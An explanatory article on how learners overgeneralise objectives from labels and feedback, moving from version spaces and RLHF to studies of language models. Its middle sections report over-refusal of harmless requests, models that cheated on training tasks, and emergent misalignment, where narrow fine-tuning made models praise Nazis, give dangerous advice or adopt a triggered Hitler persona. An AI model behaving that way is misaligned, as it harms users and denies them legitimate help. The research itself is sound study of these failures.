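# Overgeneralisation of objectives learned from human feedback, and conservative inference as a safeguard

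## How a machine learns an objective from labels, and what it means to overgeneralise

Overgeneralisation in machine learning means applying a learned rule or objective to cases the teacher did not mean it to cover. The teacher is whoever supplies the labels, examples or corrections, whether one person or a few thousand paid annotators. Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, so the problem is as old as the study of learning. It matters more now because developers use human judgements to set an AI system's objective, and a system with the wrong objective can do more harm than one that only misclassifies things. Conservative inference is a family of safeguards in which the learner extends the teacher's judgements only as far as the evidence requires, or acts only where all the interpretations it has not ruled out agree.

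A label is a human judgement attached to an example. It can be a yes or no, a score, or a preference between two outputs. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, describes the standard setup for yes-or-no labels. Some fixed function, unknown to the learner, gives the right label for every example. The learner sees a sample of labelled examples and searches a set of candidate functions, called the hypothesis class, for one close to the unknown function. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, imagine a newcomer to a Pacific island who must predict from colour and softness whether a papaya will taste good. One possible hypothesis class contains every rule of the form "tasty if the colour lies between these two shades and the softness between these two values". After tasting a few papayas, the newcomer chooses a rule from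 this class that fits them.

### Seven labels and four rules

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, gave a smaller example in *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. A teacher has a class of numbers in mind and, when asked, says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit all seven answers, but they classify some other numbers differently.

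| Rule | −1 | 7 | 9 | 23 | Numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | yes | yes | yes | yes | infinitely many |
| Odd, from 3 to 19 | no | yes | yes | no | 9 |
| Prime, from 3 to 19 | no | yes | no | no | 7 |
| Exactly 3, 5, 13 and 19 | no | no | no | no | 4 |

Every "no" in the sample happens to be even, so oddness alone separates the two groups. "Odd" is also the shortest rule, so a learner that looks for the simplest fit will choose it. It will then accept −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, a 954-digit number that has little in common with 3 or 19 except that it is odd.

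Whether this is overgeneralisation depends on what the teacher meant, and the seven labels don't settle that. If the teacher meant odd numbers, "odd" is right and the other three rules are too narrow. One more query could narrow the choice considerably. A "no" on 9 would eliminate both odd rules, but a "no" on −1 would eliminate only the broadest rule.

The version space is the set of hypotheses in the class that agree with every label so far. If the class contains only these four rules, all four are still in the version space after seven labels. Version-space algorithms, which date from the 1970s, keep track of this set as labels arrive. A learner need not pick a single hypothesis from the set. It can abstain by answering "don't know" or handing the decision to a human. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers.

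Suppose the learner answers only when every rule in the version space gives the same answer. With all four rules in the class, it will never answer yes to a new number, because the rule "exactly these four" rejects every new number. Without that rule, it answers yes to 7, 11 and 17, no to every even number, and "don't know" to −1, 9 and 23. How much a cautious learner can do therefore depends on which rules the designer included in the class.

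### Why a learner needs a bias

Allowing every possible rule doesn't let a designer avoid the choice, because the labels then don't favour either answer for an unlabelled case. Of the whole numbers from 1 to 28, seven have labels. Each of the other 21 could be accepted or rejected, so 2^21 rules, or 2,097,152, fit the teacher's answers perfectly. Exactly half of these rules accept 9, and the same is true for 23 and every other unlabelled number.

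*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general version. If a function has n possible inputs and k possible outputs, then k^(n−m) functions fit any m observations, and at each unobserved input, equal numbers of those functions give each of the k outputs. In the paper's example, there are 19 inputs and 19 outputs. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must guess where 0 goes. Most people would guess 0, but about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, including a cubic (modulo 19) that sends 0 to 9.

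This is a form of the "no free lunch" theorem, which goes back to David Hume's problem of induction. That the sun has risen every day so far does not logically entail that it will rise tomorrow. Experience of which assumptions worked in the past does not get round the theorem because, as Ebtekar and colleagues show, generalising from old problems to a new one is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies.

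So a learner needs an inductive bias, which Tom Mitchell defined in 1980 as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another beyond consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins's survey). The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, distinguishes a restriction bias, which excludes some rules from the class, from a preference bias, which keeps them but ranks some above others. For example, admitting only four rules about numbers is a restriction bias, while choosing "odd" because it is short is a preference bias.

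Animals have biases too, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use two famous experiments to show how a good bias helps learning. Rats that fall ill after eating a new food later avoid its taste, but they do not learn to avoid a food that is followed by an electric shock, even after many repetitions. B. F. Skinner's pigeons had no similar bias to stop them linking the food to their own actions. A machine fed them at fixed intervals regardless of what they did, and each bird came to repeat whatever it had been doing when the food first arrived.

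Large neural networks generalise well in practice, despite the no free lunch theorem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) offers the explanation that real-world problems share a good deal of structure, which suits the biases of neural networks. But this explanation is about problems on the whole, and a learner that prefers simple rules can do well across thousands of tasks and still choose "odd" in the one where the teacher meant something narrower. Conservative inference is also biased, because it replaces the preference for simple rules with a preference for narrow ones, which needs its own justification.

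### When the right rule is missing, and when the cases change

Most guarantees about learning assume realisability, which means that the hypothesis class contains the rule the teacher has in mind. Suppose the teacher in the number example meant "prime", with no upper or lower limit. That rule fits all seven labels but is not among the four rules. The number 2 is prime, but all four rules reject it, so even a learner that answers only when the version space is unanimous will wrongly answer no instead of abstaining.

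When realisability holds, a finite class of rules brings strong guarantees, one of which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive as follows. A rule is bad if it errs on more than a share ε of cases. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Summing over all |H| rules in the class gives a chance of at most |H|e^(−εm) that any bad rule fits all m examples. This bound falls to δ when m reaches ln(|H|/δ)/ε. For a class of a million rules, 169 labels give 95 per cent confidence that every rule consistent with them errs on at most one case in ten.

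The guarantee covers only cases that come from the same source as the examples. If the teacher draws numbers only from 3 to 20, "odd" and "odd, from 3 to 19" agree on all of them, so no number of labels from that range can distinguish the two rules. But they give different answers for 23. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that perfect behaviour on the training cases need not constrain behaviour in deployment.

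A difference between the situations in training and those in use is called a distribution shift. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines it formally as unequal training and test distributions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then works at night. The inputs change but the right answers don't, since a pedestrian at night is still a pedestrian. Sometimes the right answers change too, for instance when people revise what a label means, and then even a perfectly learned rule becomes outdated.

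### Two ways to be wrong, and what each costs

Memorising is the opposite failure to overgeneralising. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a spam filter that stores every message the user has marked as spam and blocks only exact matches, so it lets all new spam through. In their papaya island example, a memoriser predicts "tasty" only for papayas identical to those already found tasty. It makes no mistakes on the sample, but on an island where half the papayas are tasty it is wrong half the time. The rule "exactly 3, 5, 13 and 19" memorises numbers in the same way. Both that rule and "odd" fit all seven labels, so a perfect training score is no evidence against either memorising or overgeneralising.

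Suppose the teacher meant the primes from 3 to 19. The rule "odd" then produces false positives, because it accepts −1, 9 and 23, which the teacher would reject. The memorised list rejects 7, 11 and 17, which the teacher would accept, so these are false negatives.

For a filter, the two errors may be about equally annoying. A filter judges only the cases that arrive, so a mistake on a very unusual case matters little if that case never turns up. But a system pursuing an objective searches for cases that satisfy it. If a machine is told to produce the largest number that fits the rule, it returns 19 under any of the three narrower rules, which is fine. Under "odd" there is no largest number, and even 9 to the power of 999 can be exceeded.

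The same thing happens in more ordinary searches. If a learned rule wrongly accepts one plan in a million and a planner compares ten million plans, about ten bad ones will pass. If one of these also needs the fewest resources, the planner picks it every time, and a plan can often save resources by leaving out something the teacher cared about but forgot to mention. A false negative, by comparison, removes one acceptable plan out of many.

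This asymmetry holds only when "yes" means "acceptable" and doing nothing is fairly safe. For a smoke alarm, "yes" means "fire", so the false negative is the deadly error. And even when rejecting nearly everything is safe, it makes the system useless.

Penalising false positives more heavily during training would not change the rule learned from the seven labels. A reader's comment on the Arbital entry suggests making that penalty a hundred times heavier than the one for false negatives and adding a term that rewards simplicity. But none of the four rules makes an error on these labels, so the choice depends only on the simplicity term, and the result is again "odd". In the same discussion, Yudkowsky worries that training data may be ambiguous in ways the teacher does not know about. A penalty on known errors cannot resolve that ambiguity. He suggests looking for concepts that are narrow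 as well as simple.

### Learning an objective from comparisons

Few people could write down a rule for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but most can say which of two answers they like better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds an objective out of such choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, using examples of good responses.
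2. They collect human preferences between outputs and train a reward model on them. This is usually a copy of the language model, altered to return a single score for any text.
3. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

RLHF is now one of several stages in the later training of language models. Other stages use methods such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

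The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Write each strength as e^r, where r is the item's score, and the formula becomes the logistic function of the difference of the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

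If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. An answer that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance, which rises to 88 per cent for a two-point lead and 95 per cent for a three-point lead. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the actual choice. It is about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two.

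As Lambert points out, only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 100 to every score leaves them unchanged. No particular score therefore means "unacceptable". An annotator who picks the less bad of two bad answers supplies the same kind of label as one who picks the better of two good ones. A standard reward model also can't abstain, so it returns a number even for kinds of text that no annotator compared. Step 3 pushes the language model towards whatever scores well, so training can itself cause distribution shift.

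Realisability is also doubtful here. If annotators on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a true reward function may not exist where the judgements are matters of taste. They also regard pairwise comparison as a very limited form of feedback, because people also teach one another by demonstration and correction.

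### Extending labels, and trusting them

Every label in the number example has been correct so far, so the only question was how far to generalise from the labels. Real labels can be wrong. The causes Diochnos lists include human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines, failing sensors and, where the stakes are high, deliberate manipulation.

Generalising cautiously from labels does not correct errors in them. Suppose the teacher means the primes from 3 to 19 but mistakenly answers yes to 9. That answer eliminates both the correct rule and the memorised list, leaving the two odd-number rules. A learner that takes the narrower of these wrongly accepts 9 and 15. If the teacher had mistakenly answered yes to 4 instead, no rule would have survived. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* warns that a single misclassified example can disrupt the whole version-space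 method. Even a learner that only memorised the labels would store the mistake and repeat it.

How far to extend correct labels is therefore a separate question from whether the labels are correct. In an experiment with a simulated robot hand, human judges approved of behaviour that only looked, from the camera's angle, like grasping an object. Generalising less from their approval would not have helped, because the hand was already doing what they had approved.

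## Language models that apply feedback too widely

A user tells a language model, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", and the model also stops using them in messages to friends. The user meant only emails to the boss, but two broader rules, "no emojis in emails" and "no emojis", would also keep emojis out of those emails. An email to a friend that contains emojis would rule out both broader rules, while a social media birthday post with emojis would rule out only "no emojis".

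### Teaching a model where feedback stops

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, built a method that manufactures examples of this kind from a single sentence of feedback. They call it Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization, or C3PO, and it works in three steps:

1. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, lists categories of prompts to which the feedback might apply. In each category it writes in-scope prompts, where the feedback does apply, and near-scope prompts, which resemble them but call for no change. The researchers add out-of-scope prompts, drawn at random from an existing collection of instructions.
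2. The model that received the feedback answers all of these prompts as it normally would. It then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on this small dataset. On in-scope prompts it learns to prefer the revised answer to the first one, and on all the others it learns to repeat its old answer.

One piece of feedback was to answer specific Python coding questions with only code. A request for a queue class in Python is in scope. A question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing is near-scope, because it mentions Python but needs an answer in words. A question about the date of the Haitian revolution is out of scope.

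The quantity that training minimises has one term for each kind of prompt:

L = L_preference(in-scope) + λ₁ L_imitation(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_imitation(near-scope)

The preference term is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry penalty to the language model, with no separate reward model. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the original. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the scores are equal and the penalty is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the revised answer and halves that of the first answer, the scores differ by ln 4. The formula then gives the revised answer an 80 per cent chance of being preferred, and the penalty drops to 0.22. The imitation terms penalise the model when its old answers become less probable, and the two λs set the weights of these terms.

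Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, with 100 pieces of feedback, half written by people and half by GPT-4. The "follows" score below runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much better the new answers follow the feedback where it applies. The "spills over" score measures how much behaviour changes where it should stay the same, so 0 is ideal.

| Method | Follows | Spills over |
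|---|---|---|
| Feedback placed in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| The same, plus old answers on other prompts | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| Preference term alone | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The model in the first row had already been instructed to apply the feedback only where relevant, but the feedback still spilled over badly. Training on the preference term alone, which uses only in-scope examples, was no better. The fourth row has the least spillover, but the model also follows the feedback much less. Stephan and colleagues report that C3PO reduces overgeneralisation by 30 per cent, but their averages fall from 0.503 to 0.150, a drop of about 70 per cent.

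C3PO's main weakness is that it relies on GPT-4 to determine the scope of the user's feedback, such as whether a rule about emails to the boss also covers a chat message to the boss or an email to the boss's assistant. The user never sees the near-scope prompts, so if GPT-4 draws the boundary in the wrong place, the model will learn that boundary. The evaluation probably wouldn't reveal the error, because GPT-4 also wrote the in-scope and near-scope test prompts and judged the answers for 86 of the 100 pieces of feedback. Tighter control also has a drawback, because training the model to match the original's full range of output probabilities on irrelevant prompts made it follow the feedback considerably less on relevant ones.

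### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Developers teach models to refuse by training them on harmful requests paired with refusals. They want the model to refuse when its answer would help someone do harm, but many of the same examples also fit the rule "refuse anything that sounds dangerous". The two rules give different results for "How to kill a python process", a question in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026). The question is about stopping a computer program, but it contains the word "kill" and looks like a threat to a snake. Refusing such questions is called over-refusal, and reinforcement learning can make it worse if the reward model has learned the same crude rule.

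Researchers usually measure over-refusal with many harmless prompts that look unsafe. XSTest, the first benchmark devoted to over-refusal, has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories and pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026, *RefusalBench*). OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts that only look unsafe. It tested 32 models and found that the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless requests, which suggests that over-refusal is a side effect of making models safer.

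More recent results cast doubt on that. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80 per cent of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.16 per cent of the harmful ones, while Airavata, a model from India, refused 40.70 per cent and complied with 11.70 per cent. Both findings could be right if stronger safety training makes a given model refuse more requests of both kinds, while models differ in how well their training data separates the two. The harmful-compliance figures are less reliable than the refusal figures, since they changed substantially when Al Hasan and Biswas used a different model as judge.

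They also found refusals that no sensible policy would require. For example, Llama-3-8B declined to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, saying that a reply might seem discriminatory. The model seems to have reacted to the mere mention of a group that hateful prompts often target.

Most of those models are small and some are old. Anthropic reports much lower rates for its Claude models in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model. The tests used harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in seven languages. Directly through Anthropic's programming interface, Fable 5.1 refused none of them, Claude Opus 5 refused 0.09 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59 per cent. On the company's consumer website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the three models refused between 0.34 and 1.54 per cent.

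Anthropic ran these tests without the separate classifiers that block some exchanges in actual use, and much of the over-refusal now seems to come from those classifiers. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well language models simulate environments in text, recorded refusals on 41 per cent of items for both Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and on 80 per cent for the earlier Fable 5. Nearly all the refusals came with a notice that the request had triggered restrictions on cyber content. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 also refused nearly every biology and cybersecurity question in tests by the company Vals AI.

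Some of this caution is deliberate. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave Opus 5.5 choices between a sure outcome and a gamble. In one task, the model refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent of the time when the sure option came first. But a deliberate margin can't explain this difference, because no one would intend a safety policy to depend on the order of two options. The cause remains unknown because the filter's refusals don't include a reason.

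A good test of whether a model has learned the intended boundary varies only the risk of the request. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three biology prompts. One set asks for the design of a protein that binds tightly to a target, and only the target changes: an ordinary human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a toxin on a US list of dangerous agents. Across all three levels of risk, 19 leading models refused between 0.1 and 94.6 per cent of the prompts. A model's overall refusal rate is a poor guide to how well it tells the levels apart. Grok 4.20 separated them best but ranked seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 separated them much less well than its predecessors and was no better at catching the risky requests.

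Adding matched examples to the training data should help if the developer knows which cue has misled the model. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows why such cues are difficult to identify. Developers assemble the later stages of training from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and each has accidental regularities of format and phrasing. The researchers found that some frontier models rejected true facts when a question had a particular format. Although a model could learn this pattern easily, it was hard for developers to see, so nobody would have thought to write a counterexample.

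### Bad code, bad advice and broad misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with 65 per cent when the wording of the prompt evoked coding.

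Two control datasets narrow down the cause. Training on secure answers to the same requests did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Training on the original insecure answers did not have it either when the user openly asked for them, for instance to teach a class about security. The effect depended on the combination of a flawed answer and an unsuspecting user.

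The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated sets of correct and incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on any of the incorrect sets caused broad misalignment, while training on the correct sets did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect, even though a reward contains far less information than a written example. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial data also affected another developer's model, Llama-3.3-70B, raising its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent.

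The experimenters wanted the model to give bad answers on one subject. The training data fit that objective, but they also fit a broader one, which is to be the kind of assistant that harms its users. Why would training favour the broader objective?

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features that researchers can interpret and adjust. One of the features that grew stronger after bad training responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that a model learns from its initial training text to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. On this account, strengthening a villain character lowers the training loss by making insecure code more probable,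 but it also makes the model misbehave in other ways. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

On this account, the model learns the broad rule because it already contains most of it, a preference bias like the one that favoured "odd" in the number example. Some independent evidence supports this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere, but found no strong example. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat models like people, and argues for studying the effect as ordinary generalisation from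 data. The two views seem compatible, since a "persona" can simply be a name for habits that occurred together in the training text.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow training did cause misalignment, but the results depended heavily on minor properties of the data. A few good examples appeared to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this improvement came from a difference in answer length and disappeared once the lengths matched. This is a reason for caution about a similar result from Wang and colleagues, who reversed the misalignment with just over a hundred examples of secure code.

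### Telling the model what the data is for

Including examples of good behaviour in the training data does not reliably prevent a model from learning to harm its users. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. With a system prompt to format its answers as a Python string, however, the rate was 25 per cent. With the same prompt, it was still 22 per cent when only 20 per cent of the training data was insecure code.

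The helpful conversations eliminated one broad rule, but the data still fitted another, "be malicious when the prompt looks like code", because every code-like prompt in the mixture came with a bad answer. Helpful answers to code-like prompts would count against that rule, much as near-scope prompts do in C3PO. Yet even with close contrasts in the training data, a model can learn to misbehave in response to a cue. In another experiment, the training set consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

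Inoculation prompting changes the instruction before each training example but not the example itself. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with maths answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers learns both habits. If each training example begins with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", and researchers remove that instruction for testing, the model replies in English but still often uses capitals. When every insecure-code example began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model learned to write insecure code but almost never became broadly misaligned.

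Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the data less surprising. A model told to be evil is already inclined to write bad code, so training does less to change its general character. The model can fit the data by learning to behave badly when told to, with little other change. The controls support this explanation, since a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention any flaw in the code gave no protection. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper published the same month, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that instructions protect better against learning the bad behaviour if they elicit it more strongly before training.

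Tan and colleagues also caused emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This result is harder to explain because nothing in those answers is harmful. The researchers suggest that the model nevertheless treats such data as a sign of malice, and the "evil assistant" instruction did reduce the misalignment here too. However, if even harmless tastes can count as a sign of malice, the same explanation could be applied to almost any dataset.

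Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models. Its researchers reported that the method cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Dubiński and colleagues found that some of the misalignment can remain and reappear when a prompt contains a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset containing 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, written in a distinctive format. When asked its name in that format, the model identified itself as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly always stopped this, but including that sentence at test time raised the rate to almost 100 per cent. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

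Those were small experiments with supervised examples, and Anthropic's training differs in ways that probably help. Its models learn from their own outputs and reason before they answer. Dubiński and colleagues found that each of these reduces the triggered misalignment but doesn't eliminate it. In one test, misalignment fell from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent when the training data included reasoning. Stronger suppression can also weaken a trait the developer wants. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a temporary set of extra weights that induces the unwanted trait during training. The basic version suppresses that trait strongly, but the model keeps less of the desired trait than it does with a prompt.

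### Why developers want training to spread

Developers rely on the same tendency that causes these failures. Nobody can write an example of every harmful request, so refusal training is useful only if the model also refuses harmful requests that its developers never imagined. Even the user with the boss wants the rule to cover future emails. Good behaviour can also spread across subjects, as bad behaviour does. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by training on insecure code and trained it briefly on correct health advice, after which it gave misaligned answers in only 0.5 per cent of cases.

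Keeping a lesson narrow can therefore prevent useful generalisation. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes models that learned to admit factual errors and then, without further training, also admitted to hidden objectives when questioned. When the training examples included an instruction to admit factual errors, this generalisation weakened, and in several tests the models revealed no details of their objectives. The instruction had confined the lesson to factual errors, much as inoculation confines bad behaviour to the prompts that ask for it.

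A different instruction, which described the model as uncompromisingly honest, made the admissions more common. If inoculation works by making the training data unsurprising, that instruction should have weakened the spread as well. *Spilling the Beans* concludes that system prompts used to control generalisation will probably need tuning case by case.

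## Version spaces and the most specific hypothesis: the EnjoySport example

Nobody can list all the rules that a large language model might learn from its training data. But when the hypothesis class is small enough, a learner can keep track of every rule that fits the labels and tell which new cases those rules all classify the same way. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) described a way to do this for Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for interpreting chemical spectra. Mitchell developed the idea in a 1982 article, and his textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* (1997) explains it with a small example about the weather.

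### Four days and 973 rules

Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport on some days and not on others. The learner has to use four labelled days to work out when he enjoys it.

| Attribute | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | Sunny | Sunny | Rainy | Sunny |
| Air | Warm | Warm | Cold | Warm |
| Humidity | Normal | High | High | High |
| Wind | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
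| Water | Warm | Warm | Warm | Cool |
| Forecast | Same | Same | Change | Change |
| **Enjoys sport** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The sky can also be cloudy. The other five attributes have two values each, so there are 3 × 2⁵ = 96 possible days.

A rule sets a condition on each attribute, in the order of the table. A value such as "Warm" means the day must have that value, and "?" means any value will do, so (?, Cold, High, ?, ?, ?) accepts every cold, humid day. There are 4 × 3⁵ = 972 rules of this form, plus one that rejects every day, which makes a class of 973. The rules can join conditions only with "and", so none of them can express "sunny or cloudy".

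One rule is more general than another if it accepts every day that the other accepts and some further days. For instance, (Sunny, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?) is more general than (Sunny, ?, ?, Strong, ?, ?) because it also accepts sunny days without strong wind. Some pairs, such as (Sunny, ?, ?, Strong, ?, ?) and (Sunny, ?, ?, ?, Cool, ?), overlap but have no order, because each accepts days that the other rejects. The ordering depends only on which days the rules accept, so the learner can work it out before seeing any labels.

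### Finding the narrowest rule

The Find-S algorithm looks for the most specific hypothesis, which is the consistent rule that accepts the fewest days. It starts from the rule that rejects every day. Whenever a "yes" day violates the current rule, the algorithm loosens only the violated conditions.

1. Day 1 is a yes. The narrowest rule that accepts it is a copy of the day: (Sunny, Warm, Normal, Strong, Warm, Same).
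2. Day 2 is a yes and differs only in humidity, so that condition becomes "?". The rule is now (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, Warm, Same).
3. Day 3 is a no. Find-S skips all such days, and the current rule rejects this one anyway.
4. Day 4 is a yes, with cool water and a changing forecast. Both of those conditions go, which leaves (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, ?, ?).

The final rule accepts the eight days that are sunny, warm and windy, and it rejects the other 88.

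### Keeping every rule that fits

Find-S returns one rule and doesn't show how many others fit equally well. Mitchell's candidate elimination algorithm keeps the whole version space, storing two boundaries instead of listing every rule. The specific boundary, S, holds the narrowest consistent rules, and the general boundary, G, holds the broadest. Any rule at least as general as a member of S accepts all the "yes" days, and any rule at least as specific as a member of G rejects all the "no" days. So any rule between the two boundaries fits every label, and Mitchell proved that no other rule does.

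A "yes" day widens S where necessary and removes from G any rule that rejects the day. A "no" day narrows G and removes from S any rule that accepts the day.

| After | S | G | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | the rule that rejects every day | (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?) | 973 |
| Day 1, yes | (Sunny, Warm, Normal, Strong, Warm, Same) | no change | 64 |
| Day 2, yes | (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, Warm, Same) | no change | 32 |
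| Day 3, no | no change | (Sunny, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?), (?, Warm, ?, ?, ?, ?), (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, Same) | 28 |
| Day 4, yes | (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, ?, ?) | (Sunny, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?), (?, Warm, ?, ?, ?, ?) | 6 |

The rule in G accepts every day, including day 3, which it should reject, so the algorithm replaces it with the broadest rules that reject day 3. Seven rules with a single condition qualify: sunny, cloudy, warm air, normal humidity, weak wind, cool water and unchanged forecast. Four of these wrongly reject day 1 or day 2, so only sunny, warm air and unchanged forecast enter G. The algorithm then removes the forecast rule because it wrongly rejects day 4. Narrowing the rule would not help, because a narrower version would still reject day 4, and broadening it would make it accept day 3.

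For rules of this kind, S never has more than one member, but David Haussler showed in 1988 that G can grow exponentially with the number of examples. S, the cautious boundary, therefore also takes less computation.

Six rules survive all four labels. Three new days show how they vote. Day A is sunny and warm with a strong wind, normal humidity, cool water and a changing forecast. Day B is rainy and cold with a weak wind. Day C is sunny and warm with a weak wind. (Days B and C both have normal humidity, warm water and an unchanged forecast.)

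| Surviving rule | Days accepted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, ?, ?) | 8 | yes | no | no |
| (Sunny, ?, ?, Strong, ?, ?) | 16 | yes | no | no |
| (Sunny, Warm, ?, ?, ?, ?) | 16 | yes | no | yes |
| (?, Warm, ?, Strong, ?, ?) | 24 | yes | no | no |
| (Sunny, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?) | 32 | yes | no | yes |
| (?, Warm, ?, ?, ?, ?) | 48 | yes | no | yes |

Day A was not in the sample, but the learner can accept it as confidently as if it already knew Aldo's rule, because that rule is one of the six and all six accept the day. It can reject day B just as confidently, because all six reject it. The learner only needs to check the boundaries, since all six rules accept any day that S accepts and reject any day that nothing in G accepts. The four labels are therefore enough to classify 40 of the 96 days, eight as yes and 32 as no.

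On the other 56 days the rules disagree, and a cautious learner abstains. Day C is a good one to ask Aldo about because the rules split three against three, so either answer halves the version space. Three well-chosen questions are always enough to find his rule.

### Why the narrowest rule gives no false positives

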